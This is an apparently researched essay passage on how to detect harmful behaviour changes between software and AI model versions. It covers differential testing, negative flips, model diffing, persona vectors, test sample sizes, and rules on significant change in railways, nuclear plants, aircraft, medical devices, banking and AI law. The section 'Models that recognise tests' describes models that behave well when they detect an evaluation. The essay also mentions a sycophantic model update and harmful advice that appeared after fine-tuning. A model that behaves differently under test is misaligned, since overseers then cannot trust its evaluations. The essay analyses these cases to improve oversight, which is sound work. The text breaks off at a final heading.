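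A single input on which the versions disagree proves that behaviour changed and gives the reviewer an example to look at. Agreement on a thousand inputs does not prove that the versions will agree on the next one, whereas a certified bound covers every input within its limits. The value of a comparison therefore depends on how the tester chooses the inputs.

### Tests aimed at the changed lines

A project's existing tests often never run the code that a developer has changed. The change may be in an internal function that users can't call directly, so a tester has to find a public function that leads to it and arguments that make the changed code run. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) automates this search for Python projects. The tool traces calls backwards from each changed function until it reaches one that users can call. It gives a language model the diff and the route to the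 changed code, asks for tests that would make the old and new versions behave differently, and runs each test on both. If some changed lines still haven't run, the tool marks them and asks the model for more tests.

The tool reports a behavioural difference if the versions return different outputs, if they fail with different types of error, or if only one of them fails. It ignores incidental details such as timestamps, and it repeats every test to discard any whose results vary.

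Hu and colleagues tried DiffTestGen on 463 pull requests to four widely used projects, and it found a behavioural difference in 78.2% of them. Of these pull requests, 439 came from an earlier study and changed about 12 lines on average. DiffTestGen found differences in 350 of them, while Testora, an earlier tool, found differences in 251, or 277 when it wrote nearly five times as many tests. Most of the improvement came from telling the language model how to reach the changed code, which by itself raised Testora's count from 251 to 330. DiffTestGen's advantage over a third tool, ChaCo, is less clear, because each found differences in 21 of 34 pull requests when they used the same language model.

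Only DiffTestGen caught a pull request that added a single line, which converts images to another number format before the program mixes them. Testora's tests all failed before reaching that line because they never successfully called the function containing it.

Developers usually intend a change to alter what the program does, so the 78.2% isn't a recall for harmful changes. The pull requests in which DiffTestGen and both versions of Testora found no difference were mostly reorganised code, type annotations and similar edits. Hu and colleagues looked for faults in the 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had found a difference. A language model compared up to five tests from each with the developer's description of the change and classed seven pull requests as regressions, meaning they had broken something that used to work. Hu and colleagues confirmed five of the seven by hand, and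 the projects' developers had already fixed two of those. The researchers did not check the other 63, so nobody knows how many regressions the classifier missed. The comparison took about 16 minutes and cost about four cents per pull request, so a project could run it on every change.

### Intended and unintended differences

As the OpenSSH fix showed, a rule against any change in behaviour would also block security fixes. In *DEEPDIFF*, Sarker and Lahiri (2026) propose a narrower rule for security patches. The patched program must stop crashing on the input that exposed the flaw, and it must behave as before on every input that the original program handled without crashing.

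One example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program looked up a number for each file name and used it as a position in a table without checking that the table was long enough, so it could crash. The developer's patch added the check. A faulty patch instead rejected every name that the program could look up. It stopped the crash and passed all the project's tests, because no test used a valid name in that part of the program. Running both versions on one valid name exposes the fault, because the old program creates a file and the patched one rejects the name.

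Sarker and Lahiri tested the idea on 385 patches, which changed nine lines on average and all stopped the reported crash. They had made 251 of these wrong on purpose, for example by reversing a condition in a correct patch. Running the patched programs on test inputs and flagging any that crashed or failed to build caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing their behaviour with the old program's on the same inputs caught 64%. The results varied widely with the source of the inputs:

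| How the tool looks for a difference | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs random variations of the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Runs inputs from a language model that has read the code | 46% | 16% |
| Runs inputs based on a language model's predictions for that patch | 64% | 18% |
| Runs inputs based on predictions for all the patches | 71% | 30% |
| Uses predictions for that patch, and requires strong evidence of a visible effect | 62% | 13% |
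| Relies on the predictions and runs nothing | 79% | 19% |

A language model that only read the code caught more wrong patches than any other method, but a predicted difference in behaviour is weaker evidence than an observed one. When the researchers turned the predictions into inputs and ran them, about 65% of the usable inputs produced a difference.

Comparing behaviour before and after a change doesn't show whether the developer intended the difference. In one patch that Sarker and Lahiri's tool flagged, the developer had fixed a crash and also made the program stop on an error it used to ignore. They attribute only 29% of the false alarms to faults in how the tool records behaviour. Requiring strong evidence of a visible effect reduced the false alarms from 18% to 13% and lowered recall by two points.

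False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, because 65% of the patches in this test were wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 patches were wrong, a recall of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 13% would mean that the tool flagged 31 wrong patches and about 124 correct ones, so four alarms in five would be false. A developer can probably dismiss a false alarm faster than a high risk score, because each alarm comes with an input that shows how the behaviour changed. The wrong patches in the test were also artificial, and real mistakes may be harder to find.

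### New capabilities in a package

Teams also install updates to packages that outsiders write, and an attacker who gains control of a package can hide harmful code in a release. Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, compare what the old and new versions of a package do to the computer around them. Their tool lists the network addresses that each version contacts, the passwords and other sensitive settings it reads, the files it writes and the programs it starts. The measure of the change is a set:

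new capabilities = capabilities of the new version, minus those that the old version also uses

If the old version contacts one address, and the new version also contacts a second address and starts a program, the set of new behaviours has two members, however long the diff is. The tool counts the new behaviours that its rules class as critical, and gives the verdict "suspicious" for one and "malicious" for two or more.

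Jandali and colleagues tested a tool on four real attacks. The tool works out which of a package's functions an application uses, has a language model write a short script that calls them, and runs the script in a restricted environment. In the image-recognition package Ultralytics, the compromised release showed six critical capabilities when the script created a model, and none when the script only loaded the package.

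The verdict on LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, depended on how the application used it. The attackers had put their code in the part that runs a proxy server. None of the new capabilities were critical for an ordinary client program, so the verdict was "clean", but there were 14 critical findings for a program that started the proxy server. The researchers had planned the client test in advance and added the proxy test as an exploratory one, so the planned test alone would have missed the attack. A clean verdict holds only while the application keeps using the package in the same way.

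The tool also raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. One of its four successes, on a package called DurableTask, is doubtful because the researchers had no trustworthy older version to compare with, and two of the three suspicious addresses belonged to the test environment. The measure misses harm that needs no new capability. If a payment package began sending money to the wrong account through the same address as before, the measure would detect nothing.

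### Right answers that become wrong

For learned models, the simplest comparison is the flip rate, the share of inputs on which the old and new versions give different answers. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), studied it under the name "churn", although it has nothing to do with lines added and deleted. They pointed out that accuracy says little about it. Suppose the old version answers 90% of questions correctly and the new one 91%, and a million people ask one question each. The improvement is compatible with anything between these two extremes:

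| | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 900,000 | 810,000 |
| Old wrong, new right | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Old right, new wrong | 0 | 90,000 |
| Both versions wrong | 90,000 | 0 |

In the second column, 90,000 people get a wrong answer to a question that the old version answered correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls this a negative flip and defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of inputs. Others divide by the number of inputs that the old version got right. The rate in the second column is 9% by the first definition and 10% by the second, and the two rates differ more when the old version is less accurate.

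Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image-recognition network trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If improvements and new errors were equally common among these, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors, or negative flips, on 5.2% of images. The code need differ only in the number that sets the starting point, so by line count this would be one of the smallest possible changes. Even replacing AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

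Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new version to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old version got right. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new version's error rate was 30.47% instead of 30.29%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with updates that add categories, which can narrow the margin by which the model favours a previously correct answer. Some researchers set a limit on negative flips in advance and look for the best model within it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses such a limit when teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions, so that the model does not start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

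Updates to language models can also break individual answers while raising average accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six updates to openly available models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as the step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of a set of programming problems, and each update turned 10 to 17 of those solutions into failures, or at least 8% of them.

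The researchers also looked for a signal that would predict which answers were likely to flip. They tested the KL divergence between the versions' output probabilities, which some training methods limit. It helped on harder mathematics and on code, though not in every update, and added little on simpler mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's own confidence worked best. On one large test, it ranked a flipped answer as riskier than a preserved one 82% to 85% of the time. But this calculation included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and a developer usually can't know which those are in live use. On all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

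A developer could still use such a signal to send the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one update, this fixed 29.4% of the negative flips on the programming problems and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other cases that Sheng and Lu describe, it fixed a similar or larger share but brought no clear net gain, because the old model got some of those questions wrong when the new one would have answered them correctly.

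Some flips would happen without the update. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of code generation in which repeated requests produced no identical test outputs for 60% to 70% of tasks. Sheng and Lu avoided this variation by making each model always choose its most probable next token, but ordinary users get variable answers. A team should therefore first compare the old version with itself to measure its flip rate, and attribute only flips above that rate to the update.

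### Differences nobody listed in advance

Negative flips can be counted only where there is a right answer, and many harmful changes don't involve one. A team can instead measure how often a model behaves in a particular way. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in such a rate that exceeds a threshold. In its invented example, three successive versions of a model tell users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 10 points, only the second update counts as a shift. This method works only if somebody has thought to measure the behaviour that changes. OpenAI, for example, had no deployment test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update.

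Model diffing methods search for differences without a predefined list of what to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. Both start by giving the old and new models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In one method, a language model then describes how each pair of answers differs. The method groups similar descriptions and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers".

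The other method passes all the answers through a separate "reader" model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's internal activity into interpretable features. It then finds the features that appear much more often with one model's answers. Because the features come from the reader, the method doesn't need access to the parameters of the models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it can be used to identify the right model. The two methods scored similarly on both measures. The language model tended to describe broad behaviour, while the features were more often tied to particular words or symbols.

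Three experiments show what the methods can and can't find:

- One model had learned from risky financial advice. Both methods discovered that it gave harmful advice. That hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, so it applied to 17 of the 500 prompts and named the right model every time. Only the language-model method noticed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.
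- Another model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this, because the assumption never appeared in the answers to these prompts. They reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers.
- In two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found a change that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

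Kempf and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested these methods enough to use them alone in a safety audit. The evaluation checks only the hypotheses a method produces, so it can't count the differences the method misses.

Customers who use a model over the internet may not know when it has been updated. Dima and colleagues had models write large batches of fictional reviews and news items, then compared the texts on features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. A standard statistical test on these features could distinguish five older OpenAI models from one another. Such a test can show customers that a model has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

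Persona vectors look inside the model itself. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. The researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activity in the second case from the average in the first. To measure an update, they give the old and new versions the same prompts and calculate

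trait shift = v · (h_new − h_old)

where v is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a version's average internal activity. If activity has only two components, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the update moves the average by (3, 1), the shift is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A move of the same length at right angles to v gives zero. The measure therefore takes account of direction, which parameter distance ignores.

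In tests on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the shift correlated strongly with how much of the trait the fine-tuned models displayed, at 0.76 to 0.97 for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. But the shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so a large shift may reflect general deterioration instead of the named trait. Unlike model diffing, the method can't discover unexpected traits, because someone has to name the trait first. However, it may detect a trait that the model's answers seldom reveal.

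### What a sample of tests misses

Suppose a new version does something harmful once in 10,000 uses. The chance that 3,000 randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

If a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 requests, a team that runs 3,000 tests will miss it about 74% of the time. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times on the first day. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 30,000 tests.

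Detecting an increase in rare misbehaviour takes many tests. If the old version misbehaves once in 10,000 uses and the new one does so twice, a team needs roughly 235,000 tests of each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 30,000 tests of each, the team would expect three cases from the old version and six from the new, and chance alone often produces a gap that wide.

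Cormier and colleagues met the same difficulty with ordinary improvements. If a change affects 0.1% of inputs, a test set of 10,000 contains about 10 differences, and at least nine of those must be improvements for the result to be statistically significant. They report that developers already dealt with this by running both versions on as many as a billion unlabelled examples and having people label only those where the versions disagree. The other examples don't need labels because they can't help determine which version is better.

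Reading only the cases where the two versions differ also makes rare harm easier to find. Suppose the team runs both versions on a million real prompts, and the new version misbehaves on 100 of them where the old one did not. If the versions differ on 10% of the prompts, all 100 cases are among those 100,000 differences, a rate of one in 1,000. Somebody who reads 3,000 randomly chosen differences has about a 5% chance of missing the behaviour, compared with 74% for somebody who reads 3,000 cases chosen at random from the full million.

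Comparing outputs before and after a change works well for classifiers, where a difference means the label changed. Two versions of a chatbot word most of their answers differently, so an automated judge has to pick out the differences that matter. If the judge misses harmful behaviour, no person will see it.

Testers can also choose inputs that make the behaviour more likely, as DiffTestGen does when it targets the changed lines. A fine-tuned model has no changed lines, but its training data can help testers choose inputs. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that the worst answers tended to come from questions close to the training examples, so testers could reasonably start there. Kempf and colleagues also suggest selecting prompts that suit the behaviour of concern. If selected prompts raise the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, 300 tests will miss the behaviour only about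 5% of the time. Finding it this way shows that the behaviour exists, but not how often users will encounter it.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in the tests harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result.

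A comparison can rank two versions in the wrong order if one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 2% of real uses and the new version in 4%. Both always behave well in tests they recognise, but the old version recognises 20% of tests and the new version 96%. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% for the old version and 0.04 × 4% = 0.16% for the new one. The new version appears ten times safer, although it misbehaves twice as often in real use. Running more tests doesn't correct this, because it only estimates the same wrong rates more precisely.

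Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by replaying real conversations, as Kempf and colleagues did for other reasons. However, real conversations contain few of the rare and dangerous situations that matter most, and adding one artificially may make the test recognisable again. Measures of internal activity, such as persona vectors, don't depend on what the model writes. They could still mislead if that activity also changes when the model detects a possible test, so a team would have to check them on conversations from live use.

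Other proponents accept that tests before release will miss things and add checks afterwards. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) treats oversight as a combination of audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents. Monitoring covers the behaviour that users get, across far more cases than any test set. Developers can keep comparing the old and new versions during a staged release by giving each version to a random share of users. If a version gives one harmful answer in 10,000 and serves 1% of ten million daily requests, it would produce about ten harmful answers a day. That is enough to notice within a day or two if the monitor can recognise them, though some users will already have received them.

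## How regulators and developers define a significant change

A team can run two versions side by side to see how they differ, but someone still has to decide which differences need a fresh review. Regulators of railways, nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices and banks have written rules for this, most of which give little or no weight to the size of the change. Rules for AI models are newer, and one of the most prominent counts the computation a developer uses to make the change.

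### Railways

Railways in the EU follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which the Commission amended in 2015. It covers technical, operational and organisational changes, so both a new signalling program and a reorganised maintenance department can fall under it. The organisation making the change, called the proposer, first considers whether the change could affect safety. If it could, and the country has no rule of its own, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. It has to consider six criteria:

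- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
- **Novelty:** what is new to the railway sector, and what is new to the organisation.
- **Complexity** of the change.
- **Monitoring:** whether the organisation would be unable to watch the change throughout its life and intervene.
- **Reversibility:** whether it would be unable to go back to the earlier system.
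- **Additionality:** the combined significance of this change and recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant.

These criteria cover all four parts of change risk. Failure consequence combines severity and reach, novelty and complexity affect the probability of a mistake, and monitoring and reversibility determine how long a mistake lasts. Complexity is the criterion closest to size, but a short change can be complex. The file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 would have seemed routine when judged by novelty and complexity, but alarming when judged by failure consequence and reversibility.

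The regulation gives the criteria no weights or scores, so two competent proposers could classify the same change differently. If the proposer decides a change is not significant, it only has to document its reasons. A significant change needs a full risk assessment and a report from an independent assessment body. The proposer usually appoints this body, which may belong to the same organisation.

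The rules may soon change. A meeting report from Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, lists a draft mandate for the EU's rail agency to review its common safety methods. In Britain, RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* is due for another review in late 2026, after an updated regulation appears.

### Nuclear plants

US nuclear operators follow section 50.59 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It defines a change as a modification that affects a design function, the way operators perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will work as intended. Repainting a pump house would not normally qualify, however large the job.

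An operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in the form of a licence amendment, if a change would do any of these eight things:

1. increase the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report already covers, by more than a minimal amount;
2. do the same to the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. do the same to the consequences of such an accident;
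4. do the same to the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report used to establish safety.

Because meeting any one of the eight criteria is enough to require approval, an operator can't offset an increase in one risk with a reduction in another. Suppose a change doubles the frequency of an accident but cuts its consequences to a tenth. Expected harm falls to a fifth, yet the first criterion still requires approval. This makes the rule stricter than a risk score that multiplies frequency by consequences, and protects against an error in the estimate of the consequences.

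The fifth and sixth criteria concern new kinds of failure, which a score learned from past incidents is poorly suited to detecting. The eighth stops an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more lenient calculation. It lets the operator alter elements of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and use a different method if the NRC has approved it for that purpose.

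Operators apply the criteria themselves. They must write down their reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the NRC may not learn of a wrongly classified change until long after it took effect.

According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to let operators cite calculated risks, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase is minimal. Operators who did so would also have to consider safety margins and layers of protection. Operators could adopt some new analytical methods without prior approval if they used an NRC-approved programme for checking the methods and their uncertainties.

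Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reported that comments on the proposal were due by August 31 and that the NRC's chairman hoped to bring a final rule to the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027. The proposal was evidently still pending in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor change finalised under the same executive order.

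### Aircraft

US aviation rules divide changes to an approved aircraft design into minor and major. Under *Changes to Type Certificates* in the eCFR, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and every other change is major. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method acceptable to the FAA before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the applicant must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify that they do.

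Under this wording, a change with an appreciable effect on any listed characteristic is major by default, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a change is minor. But the FAA requires the holder of the design approval to classify the change, so the result depends on how well the manufacturer understands it.

A separate test decides whether the changed aircraft must meet the latest safety rules or may meet some older ones. The FAA considers the change together with all previous relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The condition on assumptions addresses the kind of failure that occurred with MCAS, whose safety analysis relied on a limit that Boeing had since raised, but it helps only if somebody notices that an assumption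 no longer holds.

Aviation rules classify changes separately for noise and emissions. For most large aircraft, a voluntary change that may increase noise is an "acoustical change", even if it is minor for airworthiness. A single measure of size therefore can't show that a change is trivial for one kind of harm but important for another.

### Software in medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer must submit a new one before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, or a major change in its intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to apply this to software in non-binding guidance, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), through four main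 questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device? If so, the manufacturer can normally just document it.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, a new submission is again unlikely to be necessary.
3. Does it create or modify a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? If so, a new submission is likely.
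4. Could it significantly affect the device's clinical function or the performance on which its intended use depends? If so, a new submission is likely.

Two hypothetical examples in the guidance could involve code changes of the same length but have different regulatory outcomes. In both, a surgical robot stops moving if two position sensors disagree by more than a threshold, and the manufacturer changes the threshold settings to reduce false alarms. In one, the manufacturer also widens the permitted movement of the instrument's tip. It concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe, but it needs a new submission because it has modified a safeguard against serious harm. In the other, the software calculates movement better and still meets the original limit, so the change passes the third question.

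A large code change can also be insignificant. Replacing a company logo on every screen may involve many software modules, but the FDA considers a new submission unlikely to be necessary. The agency also notes that a single altered line of code may not count as a separate change to the device. If the one-character OpenSSH fix were in a medical device and affected nothing else, it would probably pass at the first question.

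A change intended to make a device safer can still be significant, because it may not have that effect. For example, a manufacturer that splits an infusion pump's blockage alarm into two more specific alarms needs a new submission, because it has modified a safeguard against serious harm.

Software failures tend to be systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure every time, and the FDA advises that ordinary statistics can't give their probability. If a manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, the agency advises basing the risk on severity alone, so that changes are ranked by the worst injury they could cause. This complements scores learned from past changes, such as Meta's, which considers only likelihood.

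If the analysis shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer has to submit it even if every test goes well. If the analysis shows that the change couldn't, routine tests must confirm this, and the manufacturer has to return to the questions if a result is unexpected.

### A measured result at banks

EU banking supervisors have used a test based on a model's output. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to cover losses on loans, and Regulation 529/2014 sets the rules for changing those models. Under the regulation as adopted, the significance of a change to a credit-risk model depended partly on its effect on risk-weighted exposures, the bank's loans adjusted for risk. The capital requirement is a percentage of that total.

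A bank needed its supervisor's approval if changing a model reduced the risk-weighted exposures the model covered by 15% or more, or the bank's total risk-weighted exposures for credit risk by 1.5% or more. If the change reduced the risk-weighted exposures the model covered by at least 5%, the bank had to notify its supervisor before using the new version. The regulation also listed kinds of change that were material regardless of their numerical effect.

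Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, including €8 billion covered by its mortgage model. A revision that cuts the mortgage figure by €1 billion reduces it by 12.5% and the total by 1%, so the bank has to give notice, but the revision is below both numerical thresholds for approval. A revision that cuts the mortgage figure by €1.3 billion reduces it by 16.25% and needs approval. Neither calculation uses the length of the program.

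The numerical thresholds applied only to decreases, because the supervisor's main concern is a bank that holds too little capital. They also measured a total, so a revised model could rate many risky borrowers as safe and an equal value of safe borrowers as risky without changing the result. Kaya's compressed models had a similar problem, since many individual answers changed while the overall rate of harm hardly moved.

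This test suits banking because both versions already produce a number for the quantity that could cause harm. For most software and AI models, someone first has to choose what to measure.

### Adding up small changes

The official rules differ in how well they stop a company from splitting a change to stay under a threshold. The bank regulation prohibited splitting a material change into several less material ones and required banks to choose the more serious category when in doubt. The railway criterion of additionality is also meant to prevent splitting.

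The FDA instead requires manufacturers to compare each modified device with the version the agency last cleared. A manufacturer may make many changes without a submission, but has to submit once their cumulative effect crosses the threshold.

The baseline in the nuclear rule moves, because an operator compares each change with a safety report that includes the results of earlier evaluations. Twenty successive changes that each raised the frequency of an accident by 1% would raise it by 22% in total (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22), although each increase alone might count as minimal. The fixed design limits in the rule's other criteria provide some protection, and the NRC can look for such a pattern in the operator's reports.

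### Approval before the change exists

Developers of learned models expect to retrain them, and a new submission for each version would be slow. The FDA allows a manufacturer to obtain approval for planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes three parts:

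- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Afterwards, the manufacturer can release any version that follows the plan and meets all its acceptance criteria without a new submission. Deviating from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell and may lead to seizure or a court order. The agency also recommends telling users that the device has a plan, and updating the labelling when a modification affects how they use the device.

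The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the agency's page for the current version describes the same three parts. In June 2026 the FDA created a device category whose definition includes such a plan. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) placed this software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, under special controls.

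ArteraAI Prostate is an authorised device with such a plan. The software analyses digital images of tissue slides to estimate the risk that a patient's prostate cancer will spread or be fatal within ten years. According to the device's record at Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, the software may use images from the scanners it was authorised with, or from another FDA-cleared scanner that has passed an assessment under the plan. Allowing one more scanner might require very little new code, but the new scanner could render the same tissue differently and shift the predictions, so a sensible plan tests the predictions.

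The acceptance criteria are the limits on performance, and their usefulness depends on the tests behind them. Suppose a plan requires a new version to detect at least 92% of tumours in a test on 100 tumour images. A version with a true detection rate of 90% would pass about 32% of the time by luck. If the manufacturer tried five such versions, each on a new set of 100 images, the chance of at least one passing would be about 86%. A plan should therefore specify the pass mark, the number of test cases and how many attempts the manufacturer may make.

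### Compute thresholds for AI models

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies one of these models, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover the modification. This threshold is indicative, and if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it is replaced by a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for others.

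The Commission aims to catch modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It expects modifications above the compute threshold to do so, and acknowledged that few companies had yet made any that large. It considers compute an imperfect proxy, but one that companies can estimate and that reflects both model size and the amount of training data.

The same Act applies a different test to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Like the FDA's approach, this definition considers both the consequences of a change and whether it was approved in advance, and it sets no numerical threshold.

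California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses training compute to decide which models it covers. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Its developer must publish a transparency report when releasing a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer sets its own criteria and must explain them in its published safety framework.

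### Developers' own triggers

In their first voluntary safety frameworks, several AI companies set a multiple of "effective compute" as a trigger for new evaluations. Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for evaluations after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 included a trigger at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

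The multiples ranged from two to six, which suggests that the companies had no agreed evidence for any particular one. The calendar triggers addressed a weakness shared by all the multiples, which is that months of fine-tuning can improve a model considerably without coming close to doubling its training compute.

Later versions relied less on compute alone. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the factor of four as one definition of a "notably more capable" model and added a trigger after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped its twofold trigger and applied to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of the company's capability thresholds, including incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains.

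OpenAI's newer trigger is closer to a test of consequences, but only for the severe harms that the framework tracks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An update that makes a model flatter its users, as one of OpenAI's did that same month, has no obvious connection to the framework's thresholds for those harms, so whether anyone examines it closely depends on the company's ordinary release tests.

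### One fine-tune under three tests

Suppose a company sells software that reads a patient's description of symptoms and advises what to do. The FDA has cleared the software, and the company also sells it in the EU. The software runs on a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters that another firm trained with 10²⁵ operations. To make the answers shorter, the company fine-tunes the model on 500 dialogues of 400 tokens each, for five passes.

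Overall, 90% of the new version's advice is correct, up from 88%. But it tells only 80% of patients with emergency symptoms to seek urgent care, down from 95%. Experiments on narrow fine-tuning have produced more surprising side effects from similarly small data sets.

**The EU's compute criterion.** A common approximation for the compute used in training is six operations per parameter per token:

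6 × (7 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (10⁶ tokens) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is nearly eight million times the compute the company used. The company therefore does not become a provider of the model. Medical-device law still applies to its product, but the compute criterion gives no reason to review the change.

**The FDA's software questions.** The change isn't a security patch or a return to specification, so the company reaches the third question. A patient with a heart attack who stays at home could die. If the cleared version had no other safeguard against that outcome, the company needs a new submission. But the company will reach that conclusion only if it realises that shorter answers might leave out the advice to seek help. If it classes the change as a matter of wording, the only remaining protection is routine testing, which will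 catch the problem only if the tests include emergencies.

Suppose instead that the FDA had authorised a change control plan that allows retraining on new dialogues as long as overall accuracy stays above 87%. The new version scores 90%, so the company can release it without further FDA review. If emergencies make up 2% of the test cases, the 15-point loss on them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, which gains elsewhere can easily offset. If the plan also required at least 93% accuracy on emergencies, the company could not release the new version under it.

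The compute criterion and the FDA's third question give different results because they measure different things, so more accurate measurement would not make them agree. The plan's result can match either one, depending on which criteria the company and the FDA put into it. If a reviewer thought of emergencies when writing the plan, testing under it would reveal the fault whenever the test set was large enough, including in later updates by people who had never considered the danger.

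### The case for size

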